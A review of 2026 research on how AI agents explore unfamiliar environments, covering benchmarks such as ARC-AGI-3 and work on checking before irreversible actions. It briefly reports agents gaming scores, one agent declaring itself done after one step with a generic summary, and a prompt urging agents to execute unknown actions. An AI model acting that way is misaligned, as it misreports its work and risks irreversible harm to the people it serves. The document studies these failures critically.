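The quiz score is flawed as a measure of exploration because it doesn't penalize an agent for exploring very little. If the agent never had a chance to observe a fact, the correct answer is "cannot tell". This makes the quiz a fair test of memory, but under the paper's formula, an agent that stayed in the first room and answered "cannot tell" to nearly every question would score close to 100%. Qwen3-32B may have benefited from this, because it completed fewer tasks and so may have seen less.

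Liu and colleagues conclude that insufficient exploration is the main bottleneck. Their evidence is that agents did worst on questions about hidden properties, such as whether a box is locked, that an agent can learn only by acting, in this case by trying to open the box. But an agent that never tried could have got the question right by admitting it didn't know. The low scores may therefore reflect unjustified guesses as much as missing exploration. Reporting the share of facts each agent had a chance to observe would help separate the two causes.

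### Counting actions against human play

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, introduces a benchmark that measures how quickly an agent masters an unfamiliar game. The games take place on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The agent gets no instructions, so it has to work out both the rules and the goal. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last action or click on a cell.

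Ten members of the public tried each game for the first time, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed. For each level, it ranked the people who finished by how many actions they took. The human baseline h is the upper-median result, such as the third best of five. An agent that finishes the level in a actions scores

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

If h is 20, an agent that needs 25 actions scores 64%, and one that needs 40 scores 25%. The foundation stops a run when the agent has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, because finishing the level would then score only about 4%. The limit of 1.15 keeps a single shortcut from dominating the result. The paper gives the maximum as 115% per level, but its formula squares the limit and so allows 132%.

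Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last, and the score for the game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. An agent that takes three times as many actions as the human baseline on one level and matches the baseline on the others scores 94% if that level is the first and 70% if it is the last. An agent should therefore do as much of its exploring as possible in the early levels.

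Random play should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts for the foundation to accept it, though the foundation tolerates some lucky successes on introductory levels.

The scoring treats actions that explore the same as actions that carry out a plan. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the scoring ignores computation, so an agent can think for an hour before each move without lowering its score. To estimate how many actions human players use to explore, the foundation compares the best first attempt at each level with the fewest actions needed by someone who already knows the game.

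#### From 0.5% to 99.9%

When the benchmark was released in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%, on the semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models. This figure comes from the April revision of the paper. The foundation's later reports, *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), give 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra.

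The 62.7% score was obtained with the foundation's standard harness, the program that passes observations to the model and its actions to the game. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own context-management features, which determine what the model can still see of its earlier observations and reasoning. The 37-point difference therefore came from the software around the model.

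On a version of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had developed using a few of the games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

The rise over these six months is good evidence that some agents can now explore unfamiliar games efficiently, since they aren't told the goal and random play rarely makes progress. But the score also depends on perception, memory and planning, and researchers disagree about which of these limits agents. The foundation concluded from the Duke result that perceiving the grid was not the limiting factor, whereas *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, determines performance. Some of the rise could also come from training, since the foundation warns that developers can prepare agents on many similar games.

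The total score doesn't show how many levels an agent completed. An agent that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline would score about 63%, while one that matched the baseline on the first four of five levels but never finished the last would score 67%.

Comparisons between papers also need care. *Schema* (2026) reports results on the 25 public games because the others are not available for general academic use. The public games are easier, and the foundation says scores on them are not a valid measure of progress.

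### Benchmarks without danger

None of these five benchmarks scores safety. Readings in MAD Physics use up the budget but can't do damage, and a probe in AdaExploreBench is only a question about an invented case. ExplorationBench runs its test programs in a sandbox, and Task2Quiz takes place in a text game.

ARC-AGI-3 accounts for risk only by counting actions, on the grounds that an agent that takes fewer actions is less exposed to hazards. This is true when every action carries a similar risk, as in the corridor with a 1% danger at each step. But a reckless shortcut that saves actions raises the score. If an agent loses a life and has to repeat part of a level, only the extra actions lower its score.

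The robotic experiments described earlier, such as those with ActSafe and the container-pushing arm, counted safety violations during exploration but provided less information about their severity. In the container trials, a can that tilts one degree past the limit and a can that falls over each count as one violation.

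## Getting language-model agents to explore

Language-model agents often settle on the first plan that seems to work and spend the rest of their budget on small variations of it. Researchers call this premature commitment or premature exploitation. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured it with three search problems. In each, the agent can make a fixed number of queries about something hidden, and its score is the best result it found as a fraction of the best possible. All three problems include inferior solutions that are easy to find early.

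- **Curve.** The agent picks a number between 0 and 10 and learns the height of a hidden curve at that point. The curve has seven low hills, none higher than 5, and one narrow peak with a height of 20.
- **Tree.** The agent starts at the root of a tree with 772 nodes and can query any node next to one it already knows. Three of the six main branches start slightly higher than the others but level off and end at about 16. The other three start at 1 and rise by 4 at every step, up to 45.
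- **Switches.** The agent sets 15 switches on or off and learns how many of 120 conditions it has met. Eighty of these are copies of a single condition that depends on four particular switches. The other conditions reveal nothing about those four.

JafariRaviz and colleagues compared the models with search programs a few lines long. The program for the curve spreads 80% of its queries over the whole range and makes the rest near the best point found so far. The one for the tree chooses nodes at random, with more weight on those whose parent has a high value. The one for the switches tries random settings for half the budget, then changes one switch at a time.

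The table gives average scores with 48 queries, including runs in which the researchers split the budget into four.

| | Curve | Tree | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple search program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5, one run | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5, best of four short runs | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5 mini, one run | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini, best of four short runs | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
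| Qwen2.5-7B, one run | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, best of four short runs | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.63 |

In single runs, the simple programs beat all ten model configurations on all three problems. In one failed run on the curve, Qwen2.5-7B spread out its first six queries and made the other 42 near low hills. Larger budgets helped the models much less than they helped the programs. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on the curve with 36 queries and lower with 48, though this could be chance. More reasoning did not reliably help either. GPT-5 mini's score on the curve fell from 0.77 to 0.58 when it reasoned longer.

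The agents had enough queries to solve the tree. According to the instructions, neighbouring values differ by at most 4. An agent that made two queries in each of the six branches would see three branches rising at the maximum rate, and it could reach the end of one with ten more, for a total of 22 queries.

### Why splitting the budget can help

One way to use the budget is to split it into short runs that share no information and count only the best result. This can never beat the best possible single run, because one long run could make all the same queries, but it can help an agent that seldom changes course.

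Suppose an agent picks one of the tree's six branches at random and follows it to the end. Half the time the branch is good and the agent scores 1. Otherwise it uses most of its budget in an inferior branch and scores about 0.36, for an average of 0.68. Four runs of 12 queries, each just long enough to reach the end of a good branch, give the agent a 1 − 0.5⁴ = 94% chance of picking a good branch at least once and raise its average score to about 0.95. GPT-5's scores of 0.63 and 0.94 are close to these averages.

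More generally, let q(x) be the probability of success with a fraction x of some maximum budget. Splitting x into p equal runs helps if

1 − (1 − q(x/p))ᵖ > q(x)

JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that if the chance of success with budget x is q(x) = c · xᵅ, with α between 0 and 1, splitting the budget into shorter runs helps whenever the budget is below some threshold. If α is 0.5, half the budget gives 71% of the original chance of success. An agent with a 30% chance in one long run then has a 21% chance in each half-length run, and a 38% chance of succeeding in at least one of the two. If the long run already succeeds 90% of the time, splitting lowers the chance to 87%.

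The paper's text describes gains for all models on all tasks, but its results include some declines. GPT-5 did slightly worse on the switches with four runs than with one, and Qwen3-4B did worse in the tree with two or three runs than with one. The method also needs an environment in which each run can start afresh. Queries don't change the environment in these problems, but an agent that deletes a file in one run needs a new copy of the environment for the next.

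Replacing the agent's full history with a periodic summary also helped. With six summaries, Qwen2.5-7B's score on the curve rose from 0.33 to 0.62, and with four, its score on the switches rose from 0.45 to 0.66. For the curve, the summaries listed the intervals the agent had not yet explored and included a question about whether it was stuck near a low hill. Directed exploration requires this kind of record of what the agent doesn't know. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of that record from the benefit of a shorter history.

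### Rewarding agents for what they discover

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested whether agents would explore when their only task was to learn about their surroundings. They used three text-based environments: ALFWorld, which simulates household chores; ScienceWorld, which simulates simple experiments; and TextCraft, where the agent has to discover recipes for making objects. The agent had up to 100 steps.

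To score the result, Ye and colleagues extracted a list of M checkpoints from each environment's own software. A checkpoint is a place, an object or a possible action. Exploration Checkpoint Coverage is the fraction of them that the agent discovers during its exploration τ:

ECC(τ) = (1/M) · Σ 1[cᵢ ∈ τ]

The term 1[cᵢ ∈ τ] is 1 if the agent has discovered checkpoint cᵢ and 0 otherwise. A place counts as discovered when the agent receives its description. An object counts when it appears after the agent interacts with or examines something, and an action counts only when the agent carries it out successfully. A program checks these conditions by matching text, so no language model has to judge the result.

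After exploring, each agent wrote a summary, which Ye and colleagues gave to an untrained Qwen3-4B model, the executor. The executor then attempted tasks in the same environment. Without a summary, it succeeded 23.4% of the time on average.

| Explorer | Coverage | Change in the executor's success, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |
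| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Training on task rewards alone made both Qwen models explore less. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-7B typically stopped after about ten of the 100 steps available. One model trained this way declared itself finished after one step and wrote a summary of what households usually contain.

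All five small explorers had low coverage, and their summaries reduced the executor's success compared with no exploration. Among these five, higher coverage did not mean less harm. Qwen3-4B's summaries did less harm after task training, even though its coverage had fallen by almost ten points.

#### Alternating two kinds of training

Ye and colleagues then used coverage as a reward. In their training method, GRPO, a model makes eight attempts from the same starting point, and training makes the behaviour in the above-average attempts more likely. For every five attempts at tasks, scored by success, they included one attempt at free exploration, scored by coverage. The table gives Qwen3-4B's average success rate in the three environments.

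| Training | Starts the task at once | Explores first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Exploration only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Both | 77.2% | 79.5% |

The agent trained on both exploration and tasks scored 79.5%, against 73.5% for the agent trained only on tasks. More than half of this six-point advantage appeared even when the agents did not explore first, so training on exploration seems to have improved how the agent worked on ordinary tasks. In failed runs, the share of repeated actions fell from 63.4% to 24.9%, and the agent recovered from 20.1% of its errors, while the task-only agent recovered from none. One task-only agent ended its run by repeatedly trying to cool a mug in a fridge that it wasn't standing next to. Exploring first added another 2.3 points for the agent with both kinds of training, but took extra steps.

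When Ye and colleagues limited the explorers in ALFWorld to ten steps, the explorers' summaries lowered the executor's success, whether or not the explorer had trained on coverage. An executor that relies too heavily on a partial account of a house may do worse than one with no account. A designer who has only a few steps for exploration should therefore test whether they help before making them part of every task.

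Newer models have superseded GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the Qwen models in these experiments predate Qwen3.5. GPT-5 also ran at its minimum reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that the best agents now explore far better than these results indicate. However, the AdaExploreBench results suggest that newer models may still choose their probes poorly.

### Telling the agent the odds

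Some agents have the opposite problem and don't stop when they should. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), researchers copied an agent's history at each decision, asked the copy how useful the latest result had been, and let the original continue undisturbed. The agents, all small, older models, rarely stopped when their copies judged the results useless.

Ding and colleagues address both problems with Calibrate-Then-Act, a method that gives the agent explicit estimates of the relevant probabilities before it decides whether to check something or commit. The prompting-only version includes these estimates in the agent's instructions, and the other version also trains the agent with them by reinforcement learning.

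Ding and colleagues first tried the method on their box problem, with three boxes and known probabilities. Qwen3-8B followed the best policy in 94% of games when it received the probabilities and could reason before answering. It did so in 20% of games when it received the probabilities but couldn't reason first, and in 23% when it could reason but didn't receive the probabilities, though an agent without the probabilities can find the best policy only by luck.

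In real tasks, someone has to estimate the probabilities. For factual questions, Ding and colleagues asked the model how confident it was that it could answer from memory, then corrected that confidence using questions with known answers. For example, if the model had been right on only 30% of the questions where it claimed 90% confidence, the program would replace 90% with 30%. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 62 percentage points to 3.

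The agent then had to decide whether to search before answering each of 1,000 questions. Searching reduced its reward by a random discount.

| Strategy | Searched | Correct | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always search | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Agent decides, no estimates | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Agent decides, with estimates | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

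The estimates made the agent respond more to the discount, but average reward rose by only 0.010. The comparison also includes only prompted agents, so it doesn't show whether the method beats ordinary reinforcement learning on questions.

The file-reading task does include that comparison. A small program estimated the probability of each format detail from the file's name. Its best guess was right 67% of the time, close to the maximum possible given how the files were generated. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent always tested at least one detail before running its code, regardless of the relative penalties for testing and running code. The agent trained with the estimates sometimes ran its code first, depending on those penalties. Its average reward was 0.268, compared with 0.259 for ordinary reinforcement learning.

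This advantage was statistically significant in two of the four cost settings, where running the code cost no more than a test. An agent that used the same estimates but always ran its code first was statistically indistinguishable from the trained agent in three settings. In the fourth, where a run cost as much as four tests, always testing first did just as well. A designer who knows the costs in advance could therefore choose between these two fixed rules and skip the training. Unlike either rule, the trained agent can adapt when costs vary from task to task.

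The quality of the probability estimates also affects reward. When Ding and colleagues replaced the estimates with equal probabilities for all options, the average reward fell from 0.269 to 0.251. It fell further, to 0.203, when the estimates gave 95% confidence to wrong options.

### Adding a limit on harm

These three studies count steps, queries and lost reward, but not irreversible harm. Coverage could even encourage such harm, because an action counts only once the agent has carried it out. An agent that recognised a delete command and left it alone would get no credit for finding it. In their exploration prompt, Ye and colleagues ask the agent to track which actions are irreversible, but also tell it not to assume how an action behaves and to "execute it and observe the actual result". That instruction is reasonable in a simulated kitchen but dangerous on a company's servers. For practical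 use, they recommend permission controls, monitoring and human oversight.

Other researchers have begun to test whether agents check for relevant information before taking an irreversible step. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes two such benchmarks. Near-Miss tests whether an agent has read the information a policy requires before it changes anything, and AgentAbstain tests whether it holds back from irreversible actions when it should. In *SEAM* (2026), each screen looks harmless by itself, and the agent can recognize the harm only by combining facts from different pages. For example, an agent might order a dish with nuts for a guest whose allergy is recorded on another page. The irreversible step is the final confirmation, so the agent can check first.

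#### The same belief, different stakes

In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study agents that act on information stored in earlier sessions. They add a limit on harm to the agent's choice between checking and committing, and they also let it decline to act. Whether the agent should check a stored fact depends on how it is about to use that fact.

Suppose an agent has a stored delivery address with a 10% chance of being out of date. Declining to ship costs 10 dollars, and a check costs 1 dollar and is right 95% of the time. If a wrong address means losing the parcel, the lowest expected cost comes from these choices:

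- For a 20-dollar parcel, ship without checking. The expected loss is 2 dollars, compared with 2.50 if the agent checks first.
- For a 500-dollar parcel, check first and decline if the check contradicts the address. This costs 4.90 dollars on average, less than the 10 dollars for declining at once.
- For a 2,000-dollar parcel, decline without checking. Even after a favourable check, the expected loss would be 11.63 dollars, so no result could justify shipping.

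As with the dock robot's stopping rule, a threshold in bits would treat all three cases alike.

Wang and colleagues' program, AMV-Guard, adds a separate limit on the probability of a large loss. It lets an action proceed only if

E[loss] ≤ min(δ, κ) and P(loss > δ) ≤ ε

Here κ is the loss from declining, δ is the largest acceptable expected loss, and ε limits the chance of a loss greater than δ. If the action doesn't qualify, the program looks for a check whose result could change the decision enough to justify running it. It also looks two checks ahead, because one check may not be enough by itself.

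In ToolSandbox, a simulated set of phone tools, two thirds of the actions the agent first proposed would have been harmful. An adapted version of Calibrate-Then-Act carried out a harmful action in 63.6% of cases, and AMV-Guard in none. AMV-Guard acted in only 44.2% of cases, compared with 96.9% for the adapted method, but it allowed every safe action the agent first proposed. The adapted method did very little checking, perhaps because Ding and colleagues designed the original for tasks in which a mistake loses only the reward.

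The zero covers only errors that AMV-Guard could assess. When Wang and colleagues also counted cases where the agent had misunderstood its task or planned badly, 7.0% of runs caused harm. The main test used a Qwen3.5 model. AMV-Guard also had no measured failures of its own with another Qwen3.5 model and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

The results were weaker in AppWorld, another simulation, where Wang and colleagues used only the core of the method. Harmful actions fell from 19.0% without a safeguard to 7.9%, but the program also blocked about 30% of safe actions, and task success fell from 35.5% to 28.0%. Both simulations count only the kinds of harm their designers included, which leaves out damage to reputation and delayed effects.

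#### Probing for reasons not to act

The program in *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) keeps a list of possible situations that should include the true one with at least 95% probability. It allows an action only if it is safe in every situation on the list. Otherwise, the program takes the probe expected to rule out the greatest number of dangerous situations for the resources it uses.

Suppose an agent's memory lists a folder as temporary, but someone may since have made it shared. Checking the folder's owner could rule this out. Reading its file names might yield more bits of information overall, but has value under this rule only if it helps to show that deletion is safe.

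In Akewar and Ranjan's simulator, acting on the most likely situation was unsafe 41.2% of the time. One randomly chosen probe reduced this to 4.8%, and up to two targeted probes reduced it to 2.6%. The full version completed 97.4% of tasks, compared with 44.7% for a version that required the same proof of safety but could not probe.

Akewar and Ranjan call this a proof of concept. Their simulator contains no language model, each case has only three to six possible situations, and probe results are always correct. When they left the true situation off the list about 10% of the time, unsafe actions rose to 10.1%. More probes can't fix this, because they only distinguish between situations already on the list.

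If a designer can copy the environment, the agent can try an action in the copy before committing to it. The controller in *PROVISO* (2026) runs each candidate sequence of actions in a restored copy, compares the results, and carries out one sequence in the live environment. The benchmark scores whether the outcome is both safe and useful, so an agent can't do well just by refusing to act.
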